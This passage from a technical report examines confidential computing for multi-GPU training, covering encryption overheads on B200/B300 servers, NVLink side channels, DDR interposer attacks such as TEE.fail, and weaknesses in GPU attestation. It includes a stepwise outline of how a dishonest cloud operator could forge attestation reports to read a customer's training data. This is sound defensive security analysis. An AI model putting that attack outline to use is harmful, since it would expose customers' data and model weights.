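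|---|---|---|
| Between VM and GPU, over PCIe | Training text, commands, and gradients going to or from the network | Encrypted through the staging buffer, with some metadata visible |
| Between GPUs in one server, over NVLink | Activations and their gradients | Encrypted in hardware, if the provider uses a driver and mode that support it |
| Between VM and network card, through shared memory and PCIe | Gradients from data parallelism | Encrypted only if software in the VM does it |
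| Between servers, over cables and switches | The same gradients | Encrypted by the VM's software, by the operator's equipment, by both or by neither |
| Between VM and storage, over the front-end network | Training data and checkpoints | Encrypted only if the customer encrypts the files or the connection |

If the customer leaves out the software encryption, an operator with access to just one server can recover that server's gradients for the whole model. The subtraction described earlier requires only the incoming and outgoing sums, and both pass through the server's shared memory. MACsec or IPsec on the network card would not prevent this.

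How the customer divides the job also affects what an attacker can steal from the network. In this layout, each full copy of the model stays within one server, so the network carries gradients but no weights. If the customer instead shards the model across all 64 GPUs, the weights cross the network during every forward pass. Keeping each copy within one server therefore reduces the damage from a mistake in the network encryption, although gradients alone can still reveal a fine-tuned public model.

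The eight VMs also need a safe way to obtain their network keys. The customer could run a key server outside the operator's control that sends keys only to VMs that pass attestation. Otherwise, the operator could add its own machine to the job and receive keys too.

The same 64 GPUs would fit in a single Helios rack, where the gradients could stay on AMD's GPU links instead of crossing the network between servers. Each tray has one CPU and four GPUs, so the job would probably need 16 confidential VMs instead of eight. The customer would also have to rely on AMD's optional link encryption and accept the integrity problem that AMD disclosed at Hot Chips.

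## How much does link encryption slow training?

Turning on confidential mode made training steps 11 to 24% longer on a server with eight B200s, and 27 to 42% longer on one with eight B300s. If steps took 13% longer, a 30-day run would take 34 days. Link encryption probably causes only part of this delay. All the other protections were turned on at the same time in these tests, and a server with Hopper GPUs slowed by a similar amount even though its NVLink traffic was unencrypted.

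### Tests on eight B200s

Asad and Grunseid ran each test on the same Intel server with confidential mode on and with it off. In the protected runs, the job ran in a TDX confidential VM and the GPUs encrypted their NVLink traffic. The unprotected runs used an ordinary VM with the same disks and GPUs. They restarted the server before each measurement because earlier jobs can leave a GPU running slowly. One early test without a restart showed a 16% loss when the true figure was 2%.

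They first tested the links alone, using four of the GPUs. Some transfers used the copy engines, and others used the GPUs' main processors (SMs), which also do the arithmetic.

| Link test | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy engine, reading | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
| Copy engine, writing | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −11% |
| SMs, reading | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18% |
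| SMs, writing | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| All-to-all (every GPU sends different data to every other) | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Delay for a small write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | About 4 times longer |

The speeds in the first four rows are more than four GPUs can send at once, so they are probably totals for the 12 possible sender–receiver pairs. That would mean about 764 GB/s per pair for unencrypted reads. The paper reports a 10% loss for both collectives, but the 16% and 13% losses shown here were calculated from its speeds.

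They then trained two models on all eight GPUs. FP8 is a one-byte number format that can speed up arithmetic.

| Model | Parallelism | Step time, mode off | Step time, mode on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 41 billion weights, BF16 | Tensor | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Mixture-of-experts, about 43 billion weights | Expert | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |
| Dense, 41 billion weights, FP8 | Tensor | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |

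Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company. They trained in-house models, so outsiders cannot repeat these tests exactly. They report no repeat runs for training, and in their inference tests, single runs varied by about two percentage points. They did not test security, so their results show how much the protection affects speed but not whether it works.

### How much of the delay can slower links explain?

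GPUs can often calculate while data is in transit. Only exposed communication, which the GPUs have to wait for, makes a step longer. A simple model of the slowdown is

slowdown = s × (r − 1)

where s is the share of the unprotected step spent on exposed communication, and r is the communication time with protection divided by the time without it.

For an all-reduce, r is 185/156, or about 1.19. To explain the dense BF16 model's 13% slowdown, s would have to be about 0.7, which means the GPUs would spend 70% of each step waiting for one another. For the mixture-of-experts model, s would have to be about 0.76, based on the all-to-all speeds. If the loss were 10%, as printed in the paper, r would be about 1.11, and even a step spent entirely on communication would slow by only 11%.

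It is hard to reconcile a 70% share for exposed communication with how fast the job ran. Without confidential mode, each GPU averaged 627 trillion operations per second. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports about 1,570 trillion for a B300 multiplying large BF16 matrices, and confidential mode changed this by only 0.2%. If a B200 is about as fast, arithmetic takes at least 40% of the step, leaving at most 60% for exposed communication. A 60% share would explain a slowdown of 11%. The real share must be lower, because the GPUs also spend time updating weights and moving data within their own memory.

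The amount of traffic gives another estimate. At the usual six operations per weight per token, the dense model's speed and step time imply about 284,000 tokens per step. Asad and Grunseid do not give the model's shape, but 48 layers with a hidden dimension of 8,192 would come to about 41 billion weights. With four all-reduces per layer, each GPU would send

4 × 48 × 284,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes × (2 × 7/8) ≈ 1.6 TB

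per step. At 764 GB/s, this takes about 2 seconds, or 15% of the step. At the 185 GB/s of the all-reduce test, it takes 8.5 seconds, or about 60%. The model then predicts a slowdown of 3% in the first case and 11% in the second. The 185 GB/s figure is low for links this fast, perhaps because the test used small messages, so the true share is probably somewhere in between.

Slower all-reduces cannot fully explain the FP8 result. With r at 1.19, they could slow a step by at most 19%, but the FP8 step slowed by 24%. Asad and Grunseid argue that FP8 shortens the step, so communication takes up a larger share of it. In their results, however, the FP8 step was slightly longer than the BF16 step even without confidential mode.

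They also say that FP8 does not reduce the traffic between GPUs. If the BF16 and FP8 runs sent the same amount of data, encryption should have added about the same time to each. Confidential mode added 1.85 seconds to the BF16 step and 3.5 seconds to the FP8 step, so something other than the amount of data probably contributed. FP8 software often runs extra small programs to rescale numbers, and confidential mode makes small pieces of work take longer.

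### Costs other than encryption

The CPU starts each program on the GPU with a command called a kernel launch. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode increased the time per launch from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds on one GPU, and that a launch took about 31 microseconds with eight GPUs in confidential mode. Verma and Drean measured an increase from 7.4 to 26 microseconds on a B300.

The CPU normally sends commands early, so a slow launch delays training only if the GPU runs out of work. Each delay would be about 27 microseconds, so adding 1.85 seconds to a step would take about 67,000 of them. If the software split each step's data into 64 smaller batches, that would be about 22 delays per layer for each batch. A layer can easily need that many launches in its forward and backward passes, but many of them would not hold up the GPU.

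Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire training slowdown to encrypted collectives. They report the same GPU utilization in both modes, which is evidence against long waits for commands. They do not say how they measured utilization, and a coarse measurement could miss gaps of a few microseconds.

Each exchange between GPUs also adds a fixed delay. For messages of up to 1 MB, Verma and Drean measured an extra 10 to 15 microseconds on B300s and 9 to 13 on H200s. Encryption cannot be the main cause, because the H200s do not encrypt NVLink. Verma and Drean suspect the GPU's firmware. With 64 smaller batches, the dense model would need about 12,300 all-reduces per step, and the delays would total at most 0.18 seconds, or about 1% of the step.

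Confidential mode also stops the NVSwitch chips from adding up gradients, which may account for part of the 16% loss in the all-reduce test. The all-to-all exchange does not use this feature, and its 13% loss is closer to that of ordinary copies.

A customer could measure the share of exposed communication by profiling the job with confidential mode off, where the profiling tools still work. If turning the mode on slows the job by more than the model predicts, the extra time probably comes from launches and other fixed overheads.

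### Other measurements

Verma and Drean fine-tuned two public models on eight-GPU servers. They report the slowdown as lost throughput, which is a smaller percentage than the corresponding increase in step time. For example, a job that loses 21% of its throughput takes 27% longer. The table converts their results to step times.

| Model and method | GPUs | NVLink traffic in confidential mode | Increase in step time |
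|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 8 B300s | Encrypted | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 B300s | Encrypted | 42% |
| Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 8 H200s | Plaintext | 22% |
| Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 H200s | Plaintext | 48% |

LoRA was slower because it does less arithmetic per step but needs many of the same commands and transfers, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time.

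The H200 results are the best evidence that much of the slowdown has causes other than link encryption. They do not show how much, because the two servers trained different models and Verma and Drean ran each test only once per mode. Measuring the slowdown from encryption alone would require turning off NVLink encryption while leaving the rest of confidential mode on, which none of these studies did.

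Verma and Drean found that large transfers kept 89% of their speed on B300s, which matches the 11% loss of link bandwidth that Asad and Grunseid measured with copy engines. Large transfers on the H200s kept 94% of their speed without any NVLink encryption, so something other than link encryption may have caused some of the loss on the B300s.

The two studies' results differ more for training. Full fine-tuning of Llama slowed by about twice as much as training the dense BF16 model. The studies used different GPUs, models and software, so their results neither contradict nor replicate each other. Some citation records list the B200 paper as Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026), which is the same study with a third author.

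An NVIDIA post includes figures for inference on B300s but none for training. Confidential mode reduced inference throughput by 1 to 7.5% for a model with 397 billion weights. NVIDIA attributes the loss to slower launches and slower transfers from the CPU, and does not list NVLink encryption as a cause.

Inference results are a poor guide to how much link encryption slows training. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, a well-configured inference job on eight GPUs lost only about 3% of its performance. But inference usually spends most of its time generating one token at a time for each user, which sends little data between GPUs.

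Yin and Wang of Phala, another confidential-computing company, measured 510 GB/s over NVLink between two B300s in a confidential VM. They did not repeat the test with confidential mode off, so their result does not show how much encryption slows the link.

All these tests used a single server. A job that spans several servers would probably slow down more because of the detour through the CPUs described earlier.

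### Why an earlier study found much larger slowdowns

In 2025, Lee and colleagues reported that protecting data-parallel training on four GPUs made it 8.7 times slower on average, and 41.6 times slower for GPT-2-XL. NVIDIA had not released drivers that encrypted traffic between GPUs, so the researchers measured an emulation, using their own GPU programs to encrypt the traffic.

The emulation's results for language models were within about 1.3%, on average, of those from a single real H100. But a single GPU encrypts only its traffic with the CPU, so this comparison could not test the encryption between GPUs, which caused most of the slowdown.

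Their software had to encrypt or decrypt data 4 × (N − 1) times for each all-reduce, where N is the number of GPUs. PyTorch, the training software, split GPT-2-XL's gradients into 142 all-reduces, so each step on four GPUs required 1,704 encryptions or decryptions. Each GPU also processed only one text at a time, so there was little arithmetic to hide the delay. Sending the gradients in blocks of about 430 MB instead of 44 MB reduced the slowdown to a factor of 3.

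The study shows how much software encryption might have slowed training on Hopper, but no product worked this way. Larger blocks would help much less on Blackwell, which encrypts in hardware. At 15 microseconds per exchange, 142 all-reduces would add only about 2 milliseconds per step.

### Which ways of splitting a model cost less

Sending less data between GPUs reduces the encryption overhead. The table shows the estimated traffic for the 41-billion-weight model on eight GPUs, with the same assumed shape and 284,000 tokens per step.

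| Method | Data each GPU sends per step |
|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism across eight GPUs | About 1,600 GB |
| Two copies of the model, each using tensor parallelism across four GPUs | About 690 GB |
| Fully sharded data parallelism | About 215 GB |
| Pipeline parallelism | About 9 GB |

**Narrower tensor parallelism** more than halves the traffic, but each GPU has to hold twice as much of the model. In Asad and Grunseid's inference tests, using four GPUs instead of eight reduced the loss from about 3% to 1.5% and delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput. In Verma and Drean's tests of another model with a single user, confidential mode ran at 59% of normal speed on four GPUs and 46% on eight. Yin and Wang report that a B300 server can be divided into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs, so a customer with a smaller job may not need the whole server.

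**Fully sharded data parallelism** can also hide some of its traffic by fetching the next layer's weights while the GPU computes the current layer. The 215 GB figure applies if each GPU processes its share of the data in one pass. If that share does not fit in memory, the GPU has to process it in several passes and may fetch the weights again for each one. Lee and colleagues measured a 21% slowdown for fully sharded data parallelism on two GPUs, again in their emulation.

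**Pipeline parallelism** sends so little data that, according to Asad and Grunseid, confidential mode essentially doesn't slow it, although they give no measurements. However, some GPUs sit idle while the pipeline fills at the start of each step and empties at the end. With eight GPUs and each step split into 64 smaller batches, the GPUs in a simple pipeline are idle about 10% of the time (7/71). Switching from tensor parallelism just to avoid a 13% slowdown might therefore gain very little.

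**Expert parallelism** does not clearly reduce the training slowdown from encryption by much. Asad and Grunseid recommend it over tensor parallelism for inference with long inputs. In their tests, as inputs grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the slowdown rose from 9% to 14.5% for a model that used tensor parallelism and fell from 11% to 2% for a different model that did not. But their mixture-of-experts model still took 11% longer to train with encryption, only a slightly smaller increase than for the dense BF16 model.

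Customers can also reduce the number of launches with CUDA graphs, a feature that records a sequence of launches and replays it with one command. In an artificial inference test on one GPU, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%. Neither team reports testing it on training, where the benefit would depend on how often the GPUs wait for commands.

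## Which attacks have been demonstrated on GPU links and on the protected systems around them?

Researchers have inferred what another user was running by observing NVLink traffic, found readable metadata passing between a confidential VM and its GPU, and forged the attestation reports that customers use to check a machine. None of these attacks read or changed the contents of NVLink traffic in transit. The forgery is the most serious because encrypting the links does not prevent it.

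### Spying on NVLink from a neighbouring GPU

A side channel leaks information through something other than the data itself, such as the time an operation takes. If two programs use the same NVLink connection, each slows the other down. An attacker who keeps sending small messages over the connection and timing them can therefore tell when the other program is sending data.

In *Beyond the Bridge*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2024) built a covert channel, a hidden way to pass messages, between two programs, each running on its own V100, a GPU from 2017. To send a 1, the sender moved a large block of data over the link between the GPUs, and to send a 0 it did nothing. The receiver timed its own small copies, which took about 28,000 clock cycles when the link was idle and 68,000 when it was busy. The channel carried 45.5 kilobits per second with an error rate of 3.22%. The team also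 recorded the delays from four scientific simulations. The traces looked different, but the team did not test how reliably a spy could tell them apart.

Much of the same team did so a year later in *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025), using V100s rented from Google Cloud and a server with eight P100s, a GPU from 2016. Their fastest covert channel, on the V100s, reached 70.59 kilobits per second with an error rate of 4.78%. At that speed, copying 140 GB of weights would take about six months, but copying a 256-bit encryption key would take about 4 milliseconds. The channel would therefore be most useful to malicious software already inside the victim's VM that needs to get a key out.

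The team then tried to identify programs that were not cooperating with the spy. The victim ran one of 18 programs, each of which either simulated molecules or trained a small neural network. The spy recorded delays on the links and, in some tests, performance counters, which report how many bytes have crossed each link. NVIDIA provides these counters to help developers find slow code, but some counters include other users' traffic.

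The table shows the best F1 score in each test. F1 combines false alarms and missed cases into one number, and 100 is perfect. A random guess among 18 programs would be right about 6% of the time.

| GPUs the victim used | P100, delays only | P100, delays and counters | V100, delays only | V100, delays and counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.7 | 92.2 | 96.8 | 97.8 |
| 4 | 88.0 | 95.4 | 89.2 | 88.6 |
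| 8 | 82.3 | 90.9 | 73.4 | 85.4 |

A real attacker would probably do worse, because the researchers trained their classifiers on recordings of the same 18 programs on the same machines, so the classifiers only had to choose from a known list. The neural networks were also tiny by current standards, and the researchers left recovering details such as layer sizes for later work.

The traffic can also reveal something about the data a program processes. In another test, the victim used Blender, a 3D graphics program, to draw one of 50 cartoon characters. The spy identified the character with an F1 score of 91.6 using delays and counters, and 86.9 using delays alone.

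Zhang and colleagues repeated the Blender attack between two VMs. They rented a Google Cloud instance with four V100s, created two VMs inside it, and gave each VM two GPUs. One of the spy's GPUs had a link to one of the victim's, but the victim did not use that link. The counters on the spy's GPU still rose and fell with the victim's traffic, and the spy identified the character with an F1 score of 88.6. The researchers do not explain why unrelated traffic affected these counters.

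The researchers created both VMs themselves, so the test does not show that Google would give two customers GPUs linked in this way. A real attacker would also have to get a VM on the victim's server and install an older driver that exposes the counters. The team tested neither NVSwitch nor any GPU new enough to support confidential computing. Neither study reports a response from NVIDIA, and *NVBleed* reports none from Google.

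### What encryption leaves visible

Encrypting NVLink would not have stopped these attacks, because the spy relied on the amount and timing of the victim's traffic and never read the data itself. AES-GCM ciphertext is as long as the plaintext, and an encrypted link is busy at the same times as an unencrypted one.

During training, this could reveal the design of the model. With tensor parallelism, the GPUs exchange data four times per layer over one forward and backward pass, so an eavesdropper who counts 192 exchanges can infer that the model has 48 layers. The size of each exchange depends on the number of tokens multiplied by the hidden dimension, so a good guess at one gives an estimate of the other. The eavesdropper could also see when the job starts, stalls or restarts. These details don't reveal the weights, but many companies keep them secret.

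Memory addresses can leak information too. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues attacked a processor that encrypted its memory contents but not the addresses. By watching the addresses, they recovered detailed patterns of the victim program's activity. Encrypted GPU links also have to leave some routing information readable.

GPUs could hide the traffic pattern by sending data at a constant rate, with dummy data filling the gaps. This would waste power, and it would slow bursts of real traffic if the constant rate were lower than the link's full speed.

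Turning off the performance counters removes the more precise source of information, and NVIDIA's GPUs do this in full confidential mode. However, the spy in the test between VMs read the counters on their own GPU, so the victim's settings would not have helped. A customer who shares a board needs to know that the provider has also disabled the counters on the other GPUs.

Restricting the counters without disabling them does not work well. When Zhang and colleagues limited the spy to one reading per second, the F1 score for the Blender characters stayed above 40, while guessing would be right 2% of the time. When they removed the counters and had a spy in the same VM as the victim estimate the traffic from delays, the score was still above 83. They say that isolation between VMs prevents the spy from using delays, so disabling the counters should stop the attack they demonstrated between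 VMs.

NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode gives one customer the whole server, so no other customer's program can use the links. Malicious software in the customer's own VM could still use a covert channel, and someone with a tap on the wires could still measure the traffic. Other customers may also share the network between servers.

The V100s and P100s in these studies were linked directly to each other, so the results do not show whether two customers sharing a Blackwell board could detect each other's traffic through its switches.

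### What remained readable around a protected H100

The most detailed public study of a GPU in confidential mode, by Gu and colleagues, found the gaps in the staging buffer described earlier. Their server had eight H100s, but they tested only one because their system did not support confidential mode with several GPUs. They also inspected the shared memory from the host, as an attacker would.

The plaintext headers on commands reveal the order in which the driver sends them and can also reveal their types. The researchers matched the traffic to a list of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development tools. A header gives the number of pieces a command occupies, and when there is more than one, this number alone is often enough to identify the type. An operator could use the types to follow what the driver is doing, such as setting up the GPU or moving memory, but the contents of the commands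 are encrypted.

The timing leak was small. The team timed 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GPU's control processor over the lifetime of one VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so an observer could tell large transfers from small ones but not their exact sizes. These transfers carry control data rather than batches of training text.

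The unprotected completion signals (semaphores) seem to result from the GPU's design. The security processor that wipes memory can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so it cannot send the driver a protected reply. The same processor reads some of its commands from a queue in shared memory. An attacker could point the processor at false commands, but it checks each command's signature and should reject them.

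The team also tested the firewall that blocks the host from the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations that hold the GPU's settings and status. They read all of the roughly 4.2 million positions in the register space, first with confidential mode off and then with it on. About 333,000 reads (7.94%) returned a nonzero value with the mode off, compared with 1,042 with it on.

NVIDIA has not published what most of these registers do. Some must stay readable so the host can manage the GPU. The researchers did not show that any of the 1,042 registers leaked a customer's data. They asked NVIDIA to explain what the registers contain and why the host needs them.

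Gu and colleagues identified places where an operator could learn something or interfere, and they judged that some of the interference might affect integrity. They did not turn any of these findings into a complete attack. They reported everything to NVIDIA's security team, but their paper does not include a reply.

The study also leaves out much of what matters for multi-GPU training. The researchers could not test Protected PCIe mode, NVLink encryption or trusted I/O, and they could not inspect the GPU's firmware or the closed-source CUDA software that moves the training text and weights. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether NVLink encryption works on Blackwell.

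### Attacks on the CPU's memory

A confidential GPU depends on a confidential VM, whose data is stored in ordinary memory modules. The CPU encrypts everything it writes to these modules. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its motherboard slot.

The attacks exploit the lack of a counter in these processors' memory encryption. If the CPU writes the same data to the same address twice, it produces the same ciphertext. An AES-GCM link uses a new counter value for every message, so the same data encrypts to different ciphertext each time.

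| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Technologies attacked | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Intel processors affected | Third-generation Xeon | Third-generation Xeon | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 |
| Cost of the equipment | Under €50 | Up to about $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the interposer does | Redirects reads and writes | Records traffic | Records traffic |

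**Battering RAM**, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that behaves normally when the server starts, so the processor's checks find nothing wrong. The attacker then switches it to redirect protected addresses to a different location. According to The Hacker News (2025), this lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay its old contents. Confidential VMs are supposed to prevent both. Intel and AMD had already released software fixes for BadRAM, a related attack from 2024, but KU Leuven says the new attack shows that the underlying hardware is still exposed.

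**WireTap**, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes traffic. A repeated ciphertext shows the attacker that the CPU has written the same value again, so the attacker can build a dictionary of ciphertexts and their values. The researchers used this to extract the key that an Intel processor uses to sign its attestation reports. According to The Hacker News, anyone with the key can impersonate genuine SGX hardware. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of equipment for these two attacks at $50 to $1,000.

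**TEE.fail** extended WireTap to DDR5 memory, which matters more for GPU servers because Intel's TDX processors use DDR5. The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines. They also extracted keys from AMD processors with Ciphertext Hiding. This feature stops host software from reading a VM's encrypted memory, but an interposer can still read the ciphertext from the wires.

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) says that TEE.fail takes three minutes and requires control of the operating system's kernel. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts the time at about 15 minutes. Controlling the kernel is an obstacle for a technician who acts alone, but not for an operator, who already runs the host's software.

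Intel (2025) says that TEE.fail does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). A security specialist quoted in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) was surprised that "physical access is somehow out of scope when it's the entire point".

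Intel and AMD documented the limit before these attacks, and adding counters and tags to all of a server's memory would take up space and slow it down. But cloud companies often sell confidential computing as protection from the provider, which has the easiest access to the memory slots.

### How a broken CPU exposes the GPUs

The TEE.fail researchers exploited a weakness in how customers check that a GPU is protected, without compromising a GPU or extracting a key from one. The GPU signs a report about itself, but the report does not identify the VM using the GPU, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. An attacker can therefore take a genuine report from one GPU and present it as evidence about another.

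For a dishonest operator, the whole attack on a training customer might look like this:

1. The operator extracts an attestation key from an Intel server, which does not have to be the one that the customer will rent.
2. The customer's job starts on a machine with no protection. The operator uses the stolen key to sign a report that describes a correctly configured confidential VM.
3. The operator adds a genuine report from a protected GPU elsewhere.
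4. Both reports pass the customer's checks, and the customer sends the key that decrypts the training data and the starting weights.
5. The operator reads everything in plaintext.

The operator leaves NVLink encryption off, so the attack doesn't have to break it. The researchers demonstrated the main steps, and The Hacker News quotes them saying that an attacker could "run AI workloads without any TEE protections". A job on eight GPUs would need eight reports, one for each GPU. An operator with many GPUs could supply all eight if none of them is tied to the customer's VM.

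According to the Ethereum forum post, the team forged CPU reports, including one that verified at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements made no sense. They tested the forgeries on a non-production system run by Flashbots, a cryptocurrency research company, and on another project's test network.

Breaking into a real confidential VM would also expose the GPUs. The VM is one end of the encrypted connection to each GPU, so it holds the keys for the staging buffer. It may also hold the keys for the network between servers, and it handles the training data and checkpoints in plaintext. Gu and colleagues point out that the VM has full control over the GPU's configuration, so an attacker who controls the VM has effectively defeated the GPU's protection.

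An interposer is better suited to stealing keys than to copying gradients. The dictionary method works when a block of memory can hold only a few likely values. AES encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, each of which would hold eight BF16 gradients, and the same eight values rarely occur together again. But an attacker who recovers a key from the VM could decrypt recorded traffic without the dictionary.

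Some attacks on confidential VMs use only software on the host, for example to send the VM malicious interrupts or read the CPU's performance counters. Gu and colleagues list eight studies of weaknesses in AMD's SEV and four in Intel's TDX, many of which use such attacks. AMD and Intel can fix many of these weaknesses with firmware updates, so customers need to check the firmware version. Updates help less against an interposer, which exploits a weakness in how the hardware encrypts memory.

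Meta said its use of SEV-SNP for WhatsApp has additional protections that would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. Meta did not dispute that the attack could still extract secrets from the AMD hardware.

### NVLink traffic on the wire

None of the researchers above tapped an NVLink connection. Hopper sends NVLink traffic in plaintext, so a successful tap would show only that someone could build the equipment. On Blackwell, a tap would test the encryption. Customers have been able to use that encryption only since about the start of 2026, so researchers have had little time to try.

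The lack of a demonstration is some evidence that tapping NVLink is difficult. The memory attacks relied on removable modules, and DDR5 sends about 5 gigabits per second over each data wire, a twentieth the speed of a Hopper NVLink lane. University teams with $1,000 of equipment would probably struggle to record NVLink traffic.

The lack of a public attack on NVLink is weak evidence that nobody can carry one out. DDR5 servers had been on sale for more than two years before TEE.fail showed that their memory could be attacked. A state that had built an NVLink tap would also have no reason to publish it.

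Keeping NVLink's format secret offers only limited protection. NVIDIA had not documented the packets that V100s exchange, but Zhang and colleagues worked out that each one carries up to 256 bytes of data by sending transfers of different sizes and reading the counters. Decoding a full recording of the traffic would take far more work.

Attacks on PCIe suggest what an attacker could learn by reading unencrypted NVLink traffic. Gu and colleagues cite earlier studies that reconstructed neural networks by snooping on memory and PCIe traffic before these connections had encryption. One, *Hermes Attack* (Zhu and colleagues, 2021), claims in its title to steal models with "lossless inference accuracy". A sharded training job sends its weights over NVLink on every forward pass, so an attacker who could read that traffic would have less to reconstruct.

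These studies also don't show whether the traffic on a Blackwell customer's NVLink connections is really encrypted. The speed tests described earlier relied on NVIDIA's software to turn the protection on, and the testers did not capture the signals to check.

### What NVIDIA says it will stop

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's design is meant to stop software attacks, basic physical attacks, attacks on the cryptography, and attempts to restore old software or replay old data. It is not meant to stop sophisticated physical attacks or denial of service.

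The white paper does not define the boundary between basic and sophisticated attacks, but one of the goals it lists is to stop attackers from using interposers on PCIe or DDR memory to obtain a customer's code or data. TEE.fail uses a DDR interposer, so it falls within the protection NVIDIA set out to provide.

NVIDIA cannot meet this goal on its own. Its GPUs can encrypt PCIe traffic, but the white paper leaves the protection of the VM's memory to the CPU makers, and Intel and AMD say that interposers are out of scope for their processors. A customer who reads only the white paper could reasonably expect protection from interposers.

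NVLink's position is less clear. NVIDIA does not name it in its goal. In a forum reply about Protected PCIe mode, NVIDIA treats a tap on Hopper's links as difficult, so it may consider the attack sophisticated. On Blackwell, encryption should prevent a tap from revealing the data, even if the attacker has expensive equipment.

NVIDIA disables the performance counters to prevent side-channel leaks, but the white paper does not discuss delays on shared links or what an observer could learn from the volume of encrypted traffic.

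Some of the gaps on the H100 may also fall outside NVIDIA's security guarantees, which exclude denial of service. For example, NVIDIA does not promise to prevent an operator from changing the plaintext queue pointers if this only stalls the job.

Physical attacks are a smaller risk in a guarded data centre than in a building where the owner can open the servers unobserved, but customers may not know which kind of site houses the machine they rent. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that attestation reports do not identify the company that hosts the machine. It suggests linking each report to the provider through the CPU's unique identifier. Without such a link, an attacker could use a key stolen from a server in someone's garage to produce attestation reports for a machine they falsely claim is in a secure cloud.

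## What does attestation of a multi-GPU machine prove?

Attestation can show that a machine has genuine NVIDIA GPUs running firmware that NVIDIA has published. It shows much less about how the machine's parts are connected. Reports from a CPU and eight GPUs can all be valid even if the GPUs are in another building. None of the result fields that NVIDIA documents shows whether NVLink encryption is on.

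### One GPU

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret identity key into each GPU. Gu and colleagues, who traced the procedure on an H100, report that only the GPU's security processor can use this key. When the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with hashes of its firmware to derive a separate attestation key. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, so different firmware produces a different attestation key. The GPU uses its identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

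A program called a verifier then checks the GPU:

1. It collects five certificates. The GPU supplies those for its attestation key and its identity. The driver supplies the other three, which belong to NVIDIA's provisioning authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root authority. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false root with a chain to match.
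2. It checks the signatures and asks NVIDIA's online service whether any certificate has been revoked.
3. It sends the GPU a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the GPU has to include in its signed report. An operator therefore cannot present an old report as new.
4. It checks the report's signature. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card.
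5. It uses those versions to download two reference manifests from NVIDIA, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. A manifest is a signed list of the hashes that NVIDIA expects. The verifier checks each manifest's signature and certificates, then compares the hashes with those in the report.
6. If everything matches, software in the VM can put the GPU into its ready state, which lets programs run on it. The customer can then send the VM secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model.

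In step 5, the verifier looks up the manifest for whatever firmware version the GPU reports. Old firmware with a known flaw therefore passes as long as its manifest remains valid, unless the customer sets a minimum version.

Sources disagree about whether the encryption keys for PCIe traffic are available before attestation. Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU releases them only after attestation succeeds. But Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the driver and GPU agreeing on keys before attestation, and Gu and colleagues' trace of the start-up process supports this order. Attestation seems to control only the ready state. Since software in the VM sets that state, the customer also relies on this software to stop if a check fails.

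The procedure and its results are the same for a single Blackwell GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

### Eight Hopper GPUs and four switches

In Protected PCIe mode, the NVSwitch chips handle plaintext, so the customer has to check them too. NVIDIA provides a tool for this, described on its *Architecture* page. The tool counts the GPUs and switches and checks that each one is configured for confidential computing. It then attests the GPUs, followed by the switches. If all pass, it checks the wiring and sets the GPUs to ready.

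The wiring check probably relies on identifiers in the signed reports. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the results for a GPU can include the identifiers of the switches it connects to. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* lists matching fields for a switch's own identifier and those of the GPUs connected to it. All these fields are optional.

On a correctly wired board, the reports from all eight GPUs should list the same four switches, and those identifiers should match the ones in the switches' own reports. The four switch reports should also list the same eight GPUs. If an operator substituted a report from a GPU in another server, that report would list the other server's switches and the check should fail.

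NVIDIA's description of the tool does not give the exact rule for comparing the lists. The documented GPU results also have no field for the GPU's own identifier in this scheme. A customer who has only those results can confirm that the switches report the same GPUs, but may not be able to match each GPU to its report. The tool may use other data from the reports to make that match.

The check would not detect a tap that forwards signals unchanged, because the tap would not alter any identifier. It would also not detect an operator who submitted all 12 reports from one genuine server while running the customer's job on another, because those reports would agree with each other.

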